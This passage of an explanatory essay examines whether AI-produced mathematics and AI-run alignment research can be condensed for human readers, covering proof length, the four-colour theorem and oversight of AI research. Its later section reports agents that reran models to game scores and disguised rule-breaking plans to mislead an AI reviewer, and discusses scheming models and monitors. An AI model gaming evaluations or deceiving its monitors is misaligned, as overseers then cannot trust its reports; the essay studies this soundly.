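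This is the second test of understanding, applying an idea to a new case, but the evidence is limited. The four players' combined score rose from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52, and one of them improved by only one puzzle. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have become better at guessing what AlphaZero would do. A comparison group that practised on unrelated AlphaZero positions would help to rule out these explanations. The researchers made that comparison with the weaker version of AlphaZero, which improved much less on a concept when it trained on unrelated positions, but they don't report one for people.

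The scoring may also have missed some learning. Grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but chose another one. The grandmasters were some of the strongest players alive and could work out a general idea from four examples. Most people would probably need someone to put the idea into words.

The method didn't always work, even for grandmasters. One concept involved giving up material for more space. In one of the first puzzles, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move but not the plan behind it. In a later puzzle, the same grandmaster considered the right move and rejected it. Schut and colleagues suggest that this concept may need more examples or may be hard for people to learn.

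## Can every result be made short enough for a person to grasp?

Some of AlphaZero's ideas may have no explanation short enough for a person to use. Mathematicians face the same uncertainty about long proofs. Optimists think that deep results rest on a few simple ideas, and that a proof is long only because nobody has found those ideas yet.

*Even more on AI and math*, by a theoretical computer scientist, describes an encouraging case. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved a problem he had posed in 2015, but its proof ran to more than seven pages and he couldn't keep all the notation in his head. He decided it would be easier to prove the result himself, and wrote a two-page proof of something slightly stronger. However, he already knew the answer and his proof resembled his earlier work, so other people may find it harder than he does.

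Pessimists reply that some statements have no short explanation. Such a statement is true only because a huge number of cases all happen to work out, and the only way to prove it is to check every case.

### What the theory implies

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A million alternating 0s and 1s have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, but a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has high complexity. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so fewer than one string of 0s and 1s in a thousand has a program more than ten digits shorter than itself.

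Something can have low complexity and still be hard to understand. For example, the shortest Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis can be described as the first proof Lean accepts for that statement when all possible proofs are checked in order of length. This description takes a few lines, plus a fixed amount of text to describe Lean and its definitions. But no computer could finish the search in practice, and nobody would learn anything about prime numbers from reading the description.

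Charles Bennett's logical depth, proposed in 1988, measures something that length does not, which is roughly the time a computer needs to produce an object from a description close to the shortest possible. A sequence of coin flips is shallow because the program simply prints it. An object is deep if every very short description of it takes a long time to unfold. A longer description may be much quicker to unfold, and good expositors likewise write more so that readers can understand faster, as Perelman's expositors did.

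But logical depth counts a computer's steps, and a person doesn't always have to follow every step to understand a result. Someone can understand long multiplication without multiplying every pair of numbers.

Kurt Gödel announced a third relevant result, the speed-up theorem, in 1936. Some statements have only enormous proofs in one formal system but short proofs in a stronger one. A standard example is the sentence "This sentence has no proof in system S shorter than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols", where S is a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic:

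1. If S contained a shorter proof of the sentence, the sentence would be false. S could also confirm that it was false by checking that proof, so S would contradict itself.
2. S is consistent, so no such proof exists and the sentence is true.
3. S can still prove the sentence by going through every string of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols and confirming that none is a proof of it. This proof is far too long for anyone to read or write.
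4. A stronger system that assumes S is consistent can use the first two steps as a short proof.

A new assumption can therefore shorten a proof drastically. But the theorem doesn't show how to find a useful assumption, and people would need a reason to believe any assumption they found. The stronger system also has theorems whose shortest proofs are enormous.

A related argument shows that not every result can be made short enough for a person to grasp, at least within any one formal system that includes arithmetic. Suppose a formula could take the length of any theorem and calculate a limit on the length of its shortest proof. A computer could then decide whether any statement has a proof by checking every possible proof up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can decide this for every statement, so any such formula will give too low a limit for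 some theorem, even if proofs can introduce their own definitions.

So the strict answer is no. But logicians prove this with artificial theorems, and their argument doesn't show whether the same is true of the theorems people care about.

### How definitions shorten mathematics

In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) argue that people mostly care about mathematics that can be compressed. Their simplest example is decimal notation. Writing 4,096 as tally marks takes 4,096 strokes. With symbols for ten, a hundred and a thousand, it takes 19 marks: 4 thousands, no hundreds, 9 tens and 6 ones. Each new symbol builds on the previous one, so a few definitions make very large numbers much shorter to write.

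To see whether mathematics works the same way, they analysed more than 460,000 entries in Mathlib. They compared the length of each entry as written with its length after replacing every definition and lemma with its full contents, down to Lean's basic terms. The written length was typically 50 to 120 words and symbols, however many layers of definitions lay beneath the entry. The expanded length roughly doubled with every layer, and the largest expansion would contain about 10¹⁰⁴ terms.

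The expanded length counts a lemma again each time a proof relies on it, so it greatly exaggerates what a person would have to study. A bigger problem for the optimists is that Mathlib consists of mathematics that people have already managed to organise, so it was always likely to compress well. Aksenov and colleagues consider the possibility that the shortest proof of the Goldbach conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) has at least 10¹⁰⁰ lines. They leave open whether the conjecture would then count as human mathematics, although a person could certainly understand and care about the statement.

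Results in some fields may also be harder to shorten than results in others. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) suggests that a self-contained structure of reusable lemmas is harder to build in analysis, the field that includes the Navier–Stokes problem, than in algebra.

AI-written proofs are often longer than they need to be because they repeat arguments and include unnecessary intermediate claims. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared 96 projects from OpenAI's library with Mathlib. For each proof, he calculated how much length could be saved by proving every repeated piece once and reusing it, and how much of that saving the proof achieved. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the possible saving and Mathlib's 73%. Among proofs that didn't call automated procedures, the figures were 55% and 86%. About 40% of OpenAI's proofs were larger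 with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% of Mathlib's.

This is good news for anyone hoping to shorten AI-written proofs, because a program can find repeated pieces. But Aryal measured only how much reusing those pieces shortens a proof. A new idea could shorten it much more, and his method can't show whether such an idea exists.

### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer, and every correct proof since has needed one too. Mathematicians have spent 50 years looking for an idea that would make the proof short enough for a person to grasp. Popular Science's *Mathematicians make a breakthrough in 174-year-old problem* quotes the computer scientist Mikkel Thorup's guess that at least 1,000 mathematicians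 have spent months on it without success.

The main idea is easy to explain. Imagine the smallest map that needs five colours, and suppose it has a country with four neighbours. Remove that country. The remaining map is smaller, so four colours are enough for it. If the neighbours use only three colours, the fourth is free for the missing country. Otherwise they are red, blue, green and yellow, in order around the gap:

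1. Start at the red neighbour and mark every red or green country connected to it through other red and green ones.
2. If this chain doesn't reach the green neighbour, swap red and green throughout the chain. The red neighbour becomes green, which frees red for the missing country.
3. If the chain does reach the green neighbour, it separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. Swap blue and yellow in the chain that starts at the blue neighbour, which frees blue.

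Either way, four colours are enough, so the smallest map that needs five colours can't contain a country with four neighbours. Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries "reducible" if they can rule it out like this. Alfred Kempe invented the colour swaps in 1879 and showed that every map must contain a country with at most five neighbours. But his argument for a country with five neighbours was wrong, and nobody noticed for 11 years. Appel and Haken replaced that one case with about 1,500 larger arrangements, at least one of which would have to appear in any counterexample.

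According to Gamburd, a reader of their proof faced 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 more pages with almost 2,500 diagrams, 400 pages of microfiche and about 1,200 hours of computer time. He quotes an estimate that checking just one of the larger arrangements by hand would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work.

Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas announced a simpler proof in *A new proof of the four-colour theorem* (1996). John Steinberger's *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009) simplified the theory further by using only the most basic kind of reducible arrangement, but it needed more arrangements and more computer time. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026), by Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, gives the newest proof, which uses the most arrangements of the three.

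| Proof | Arrangements | Main advance |
|---|---|---|
| Appel and Haken | 1,482 | First correct proof |
| Robertson and colleagues | 633 | Simpler proof and a faster way to colour maps |
| Steinberger | 2,822 | Only one kind of reducible arrangement |
| Inoue and colleagues | 8,202 | Much faster colouring, and reducible arrangements throughout the map |

Earlier proofs showed that every map has at least one place where a mathematician can simplify it. Inoue and colleagues showed that large maps have many such places, even in regions where every country has exactly six neighbours. A program can therefore simplify many places at once, so colouring a map with n countries now takes about n log n steps instead of n². For a million countries, that is roughly 20 million steps instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors. Their proof has 13 times as many cases as the 1997 version, yet mathematicians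 learn more from it about how maps work.

Inoue and colleagues expect people to read everything except the computer's calculations. They use a computer where the code is "simpler to understand than a case analysis completed by hand". *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* (2025) similarly describes the computer as mechanising ordinary human reasoning. This defence is reasonable because a person can understand why the cases cover every map, how the program checks them and how any one of them works.

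She still won't have one explanation for why all 8,202 work. Carsten Thomassen, who co-wrote the new proof, wants a proof without a computer and told Quanta Magazine that he "will never stop thinking about that" (*The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof*, 2026). Nobody has shown that such a proof is impossible.

Other proofs rely even more on cases. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that anyone who colours the whole numbers up to 7,825 red or blue must give the same colour to three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Their proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. A program has checked it, but Gamburd notes that no one has read it.

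### The finite simple groups

The proof of the classification of finite simple groups is also long, but people wrote almost all of it. A group is an algebraic description of symmetry, and simple groups are the building blocks of finite groups, much as primes are for whole numbers. According to the theorem, every finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. About 100 mathematicians contributed to the proof, in hundreds of papers and books. *Between primitive and 2-transitive* (2015) puts its length at more than 10,000 pages.

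Aschbacher's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* dates the proof's completion to the summer of 1980, when at least a thousand pages had not yet appeared in print. The case of groups called quasithin remained a gap for more than 20 years, until Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed it with a proof that is 1,221 pages long, according to *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014).

Meanwhile, mathematicians had started a second-generation proof to bring the argument together in one coherent account. *Some Fundamental Theorems in Mathematics* (2018) reports that it had reached 5,000 pages, and the work continues. Reading that much is possible, but at 15 to 20 pages a day it would take a specialist 250 to 333 working days. The original literature would take at least twice as long and is much harder to navigate.

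The specialists were also getting old. Ohio State's *Ronald Solomon featured in Scientific American* (2015) announced an article about ageing mathematicians racing to finish rewriting the proof of the "Enormous Theorem" before they died. In *All About the CFSG* (2017), Solomon quoted a referee's worry that soon nobody in the field would understand the classification's proof. He replied that a person can understand a proof without having checked every line, and acknowledged that he and his colleague Richard Lyons were still finding small gaps.

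Solomon's distinction is useful, but people who understand only the strategy have to trust others for the details. In *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker (2026) study the classification partly for the role trust and consensus played in it. A community can understand a proof that is too long for any one member if enough members know each part and can explain it to the others. The community loses some of that understanding when the last expert on a part dies.

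AI could help preserve the details. *FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to formalise major parts of the classification in Lean, producing more than 994,000 lines in about seven months. These parts include the theorem that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, meaning it can be built from the simplest kind of simple group. People had taken six years to formalise that theorem alone. The agents also had to reconcile definitions that differed between sources and correct mistakes in the literature. Future mathematicians can recheck such code without the original experts, but they may not be able to tell from it why the experts chose their strategy.

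A much shorter proof may still exist, but any proof has to account for the 26 exceptions because they are part of the theorem's conclusion.

### Length depends on the reader

Page counts also don't measure how much readers have to know already. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 129 pages, while Claude's Lean version has 13 million lines, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*. Some of the difference is probably waste, as it was in the Riemann proof. But Wiles could rely on concepts his readers had spent years learning, while the Lean version had to prove whatever Mathlib lacked.

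Conditional Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces an object when the computer already has some other information. For a person, that other information is everything she already knows. Learning a new concept can therefore shorten the description she needs to understand a result, even though the result stays the same.

The reader still has to spend time learning the concept. Suppose this takes 20 hours and cuts the time to understand each related result from 10 hours to 4. She saves time overall only if she studies at least four of the results. New concepts are therefore most worth teaching when many results share them, as in the classification.

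People may also be able to learn a concept they would never have invented. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof could be an example. Lei and Ren's readable account is good evidence that people, or at least specialists, can understand the proof's ideas. It is harder to establish that people would never have thought of them, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already found ways to make fluids break down with an outside force, and people had little chance to find the remaining ideas before OpenAI's agents did.

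### Useful falsehoods and compact ideas

Another way to shorten an explanation is to say something that isn't strictly true. The philosopher Catherine Elgin defends this in *True Enough* (2017). The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that don't attract each other. No real gas is like this, but the law is accurate for air at everyday pressures and helps people see how pressure depends on temperature. Elgin argues that such "felicitous falsehoods" are part of scientific understanding and not just a temporary substitute for the truth.

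Critics answer that the scientist understands something true, namely that many real gases behave almost as if their molecules were like this. On either view, she needs to know where the simplification fails.

Number theorists use a similar falsehood when they treat primes as random, as if each number n had a 1/ln(n) chance of being prime. This gives a good estimate of how many primes there are, predicting about 78,600 below a million when the true number is 78,498. But it can be badly wrong about which numbers can be prime together. It predicts that near a million, about one in every 190 pairs of consecutive numbers will consist of two primes, when none do because one number in every pair is even. The random model also can't serve as a step in a proof, so falsehoods can make a theorem easier to believe or remember without making its proof shorter.

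Daniel Wilkenfeld argues, roughly, in *Understanding as compression* (2019) that people understand something better when they can generate more useful information about it from a more compact mental representation. The theorems about products of four numbers fit this well. In both, the product of the middle two numbers exceeds the product of the outer two by a fixed amount d, and adding (d/2)² to the product of all four gives a square. Someone who remembers this can recover both theorems, since d is 2 in the first and 8 in the second.

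One objection to Wilkenfeld's theory is that a computer can compress a file without understanding it. Another is that the instruction to search for the first valid proof is very short but useless to a reader. Wilkenfeld can answer the second objection by requiring that the person be able to recover the information in practice. The first is harder to answer without adding a requirement to the theory, such as the ability to see why the compressed version works.

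Compression also doesn't easily account for the value of several explanations of the same thing, such as Thurston's different pictures of the derivative. The formal definition alone would be shorter, but a mathematician who knew only that would probably be slower to see when a derivative could help.

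## Could distillation keep people informed about AI-run alignment research?

Leaving results unexplained may be more dangerous in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, than in mathematics. Mathematicians can leave a theorem unexplained for years without endangering anyone, but if alignment researchers wrongly conclude that a powerful model is safe, its developer could release it before anyone notices the mistake.

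AI companies now use AI systems both for alignment research and for building more capable models. If each generation of models speeds up work on the next, progress could accelerate until people contribute very little, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* explains the process behind it, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more advanced successors with less and less human involvement. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to publish.

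Heidari and Mohseni argue that people need to understand AI-run alignment research, even though people could in principle accept safer AI systems without understanding it, much as patients take medicines they can't explain. Their reason is that somebody has to confirm that the AI doing the research is accurate and shares human aims, and a check that relies wholly on the same AI can't confirm either. They accept that this reason would carry less weight if researchers had verifiably solved alignment. But a society would still need to understand and dispute the research that shapes its future in order to decide what that future should be.

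Heidari and Mohseni also expect that heavy reliance on AI will more readily damage people's ability to challenge results than their ability to explain them. Distillation mainly helps people explain results, so it may be only part of what they need.

### What AI does now and what people have to read

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The index covers all of Anthropic's AI research and development, so it doesn't show how much alignment research Claude leads. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard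 way to measure how much of this work AI does, and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform in August. Monitoring software flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 to people. Business Today reports that the software flagged one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies that people received one in every one to two million. Staff read much more than this while supervising agents. But the monitoring looks for dangerous behaviour and would not alert anyone to an important finding.

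Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested AI on alignment research itself. They set agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known faults in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). For each fault, the work went as follows:

1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
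2. Five other agents each proposed a training method and described it in a "mini-paper" before seeing any results.
3. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another checked that it matched the mini-paper.
4. The agents trained the model for about 30 minutes, received its scores, shared them and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

Each score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method had closed. If a model went from 0.6 to 0.8 on a test with a maximum of 1, the method closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined several tests with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closed 0.9 of the gap on one test and 0.1 on another would get √(0.9 × 0.1), or 0.3, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.5.

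For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The agents outperformed the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the faults. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 attempts.

The agents wrote 1,601 mini-papers. Reading them all at half an hour each would take one person about 800 hours, or 20 working weeks. Reading only the mini-paper on the best method for each fault would take five hours. The mini-papers were repetitive. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Later methods were more complicated, but among methods from the same stage of a run, the more complicated ones didn't reliably score higher. A good distiller could probably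 cover most of this research in a few pages.

However, the distiller would have to check what the agents wrote. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent reran an unchanged model hoping to get a better score by luck, but in eight it tried to mislead the AI reviewer by disguising a plan that broke the rules. A distiller who relied on the descriptions written by those eight agents could have been misled too.

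Researchers had already tested for these faults. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two questions that required them to decide what evidence would count. The questions came from unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and the other on detecting when new data differs from what a model has learned to expect. The agents had six days and $3,000 to spend on AI use for each question. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

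The agents did the engineering well, but one got 1 out of 4 for clarity and the other got 2. One reviewer called the writing "dense and heavily hedged", even though the researchers had asked the agents to rewrite their inscrutable earlier drafts. The original paper on personas had 15 figures in its main text, while the agent's version had none. Part of the problem was that when AI reviewers criticized the work, the agents often added caveats, which made the claims more accurate but harder to find, instead of designing a better experiment.

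The experiments in these papers were too weak to support their conclusions, and better writing would not have fixed that. But a clear one-page account would have shown readers in a few minutes how little the agents had established. Two papers are a small sample, and newer models may do better, although there were similar failures when one test was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How alignment research differs from mathematics

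A mathematician who can't follow a proof can still use Lean to check whether it is valid. AI systems can do something similar for experiments by rerunning another researcher's code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that their scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether they can reproduce published results this way, rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly perfect fifteen months later. But a successful rerun only confirms that the code produces the reported numbers, so somebody still has to judge what they mean.

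Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, are mainly concerned with that judgement in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They imagine researchers trying to estimate the probability that a new model is scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal. The researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to cause serious harm and see what it does, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, measurements of the model's internal activity and experiments on weaker models. They then have to decide how much this evidence shows about the new model.

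Results from weak models may not hold for stronger ones. Chen and colleagues' methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, but those models were far weaker than the most capable ones. They point out that some faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and that people can't write tests for faults they don't know about. An explanation of their results should therefore include the sizes of the models and the length of the tests.

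Researchers also haven't settled the field's concepts. Some use "scheming" only for a model that behaves well in training to gain power later, while Bowkis and colleagues include any covert, strategic pursuit of a hidden goal. Two researchers could therefore agree on what a model did but disagree about whether it was scheming. Part of a distiller's job is to improve definitions, but choosing one too early could make a confused idea look precise.

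Even if every study is sound, combining them is difficult. Suppose ten studies each look for scheming, and each would miss it half the time. If the misses are independent, the chance that all ten miss a scheming model is

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave. If there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and all ten would then miss the scheming, the chance that they all miss it is just over 10%, about a hundred times higher than before. A reader of ten accurate summaries would see ten reassuring results, and would learn about the danger only if the summaries mentioned the shared theory. A distillation of many papers should therefore list the assumptions they share.

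The AI system that explains the research may also be the model under study, or a closely related one. Even without scheming, it may make mistakes that people are bad at noticing, because developers train models on human approval. Human reviewers may not think to look for some mistakes. For example, Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent naming a test file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. A scheming explainer could also mislead people on purpose.

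People write unconvincing safety assessments too. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with AI research and development, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Its criticisms included the sample size and framing of a survey about how people used the model. Outsiders could find these weaknesses because they could follow the argument. They might not be able to if an AI system wrote the report based on thousands of experiments and unfamiliar concepts.

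### Twelve years of research in one

Suppose people can follow one year's worth of alignment research each year, and AI starts producing twelve years' worth. If each result takes as long to understand as before, people can follow at most a twelfth of the research. To follow all of it, they need explanations that cut the time per result to a twelfth. Cutting it to a fifth would be a great achievement for a distiller, but people would still miss more than half of the research.

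If a reader used to spend eight hours on a result, a twelvefold cut leaves 40 minutes to understand the idea and decide whether to believe it.

In an intelligence explosion, the pace would also keep rising. The table assumes that every explanation takes at least ten minutes to check, however well written.

| Research-years produced in a year | Time available per result | Time left after checking |
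|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 hours | 7 hours 50 minutes |
| 12 | 40 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 24 | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 48 | 10 minutes | None |

Something similar has already happened with code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code.

People could study only the results that affect whether a model is safe to release, but someone would first have to identify those results. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, test scores showed which methods were best. Without a reliable test, people would have to let an AI system choose. Bowkis and colleagues warn that people would then have fewer papers to read but would have to trust the AI's selection.

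### Explain, slow down or delegate

Good explanations could plausibly convey the ideas in AI-run alignment research, but are less likely to convey the evidence. Twelve years of research may contain only a few important ideas, and the repetition in Chen and colleagues' mini-papers suggests that a large volume of AI research can contain little that is new. Someone could explain a new training method in a page, but the case that it worked on a particular model might depend on hundreds of experiments. Alignment researchers have no equivalent of Lean to check the parts that readers skip.

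AI companies could also reserve a fixed share of AI labour for explanation. In the twelvefold example, using a quarter of the labour this way would leave nine research-years of new results and three of explanation. Readers would then need a ninefold cut in reading time instead of a twelvefold one, or a sixfold cut if half the labour went into explanation. Anthropic has reported that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research and development went to safety work in a sample week in July, and it could report the share for explanation too.

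A company could meet such a target by producing text that nobody learns from, so somebody would have to measure whether the explanations work. Bowkis and colleagues propose measuring this with a method they call compactification. An AI agent regularly condenses a large body of research into a few new papers. A separate agent reads only those papers and tries to predict the conclusions of the original research. The condensed version scores higher when the predictions are more accurate.

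This proposal is promising because developers could train models to improve the score. But a capable AI reader might learn from papers that people can't follow, so researchers should use people, or a much weaker model, for at least some of the tests. A high score also wouldn't show that the research was right, because if the original papers all made the same mistake, the best condensed version would repeat it.

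Slowing AI development would give people more time to read the research. Quartz (2026) reports that in June, Anthropic argued for having the option to slow or pause development "to enable societal structures and alignment research to keep up". In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an actual slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Amodei wanted government regulation as well as industry support.

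Anthropic argued in June that a slowdown would let alignment research catch up. If AI does that research, though, unread results could keep piling up during the slowdown. A pause would help readers only if AI systems also stopped adding new results or spent the time explaining old ones. Even then, people would need twelve years to read twelve research-years of work at the old rate, or two years with explanations that cut the time sixfold. Slowing down and distillation therefore work much better together than either does alone.

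The main objection to slowing down is that a company that stops to read may fall behind one that doesn't. This is one reason for Anthropic to want a global mechanism that others can verify. Gusev and Bernal Neira think no single company or institution can control the pace of AI-run research, because anyone with access to current models can run agents. Their argument applies better to ordinary research than to training the most capable models, which requires enormous computing power. Politics may be a bigger obstacle. Ghaffary reports that President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves safely. But in June, OpenAI had said that democratic governments, not companies alone, must ultimately set the rules (report quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

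A narrower rule would let AI research run at full speed but require a person to be able to explain a result before anyone relies on it. This would apply Tao's rule about giving a talk to releasing models as well as publishing theorems. Before a release, a person would have to explain to outside experts why the evidence shows that the model is safe, and answer their questions. People would then need to understand only the research behind the decision to release the model.

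Heidari and Mohseni's exception for treatments that have passed clinical trials is hard to apply to alignment. Doctors can give a new drug to a few hundred volunteers and watch for harm, but researchers have no similarly safe way to test whether a very powerful model would misuse its power. The case for requiring an explanation is therefore stronger here than in medicine. However, a clearly explained argument can still be wrong. Requiring an explanation could also keep a safe model out of use because nobody could understand why it was safe, which would be harmful if a less careful competitor released a dangerous one in the meantime.

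The remaining option is to delegate the research without understanding it. Bowkis and colleagues sketch such a plan, drawing partly on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). People first confirm that one AI system isn't scheming. That system helps align and assess a slightly stronger one, which does the same for its successor, and people hand over more of the work each time. If the steps are small enough, each system may be able to assess the next even after people no longer can.

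Chen and colleagues tried one such step. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version. This is impressive for so little work, but Sonnet and Opus were close in capability, and Sonnet could measure its progress with an automated audit.

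Mistakes would also add up over a series of handovers, as they do over layers of explanation. If each handover had a 95% chance of going well, the chance of ten in a row going well would be only about 60%. Bowkis and colleagues think the plan could fail even if none of the systems is scheming, because an honest system could produce a convincing safety assessment with an error that nobody notices.

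Delegating research to AI is easiest to defend when the work has reliable tests, such as reducing a known fault. For other work, Bowkis and colleagues discuss an approach they credit to Carlsmith. People would learn enough about how AI systems generalise to predict when a system trained on easily checked tasks will also do well on tasks that people can't check. They would then need to understand one argument for trusting the AI researcher, rather than thousands of its results. That argument would be the most important thing to distil, but nobody has found it yet.
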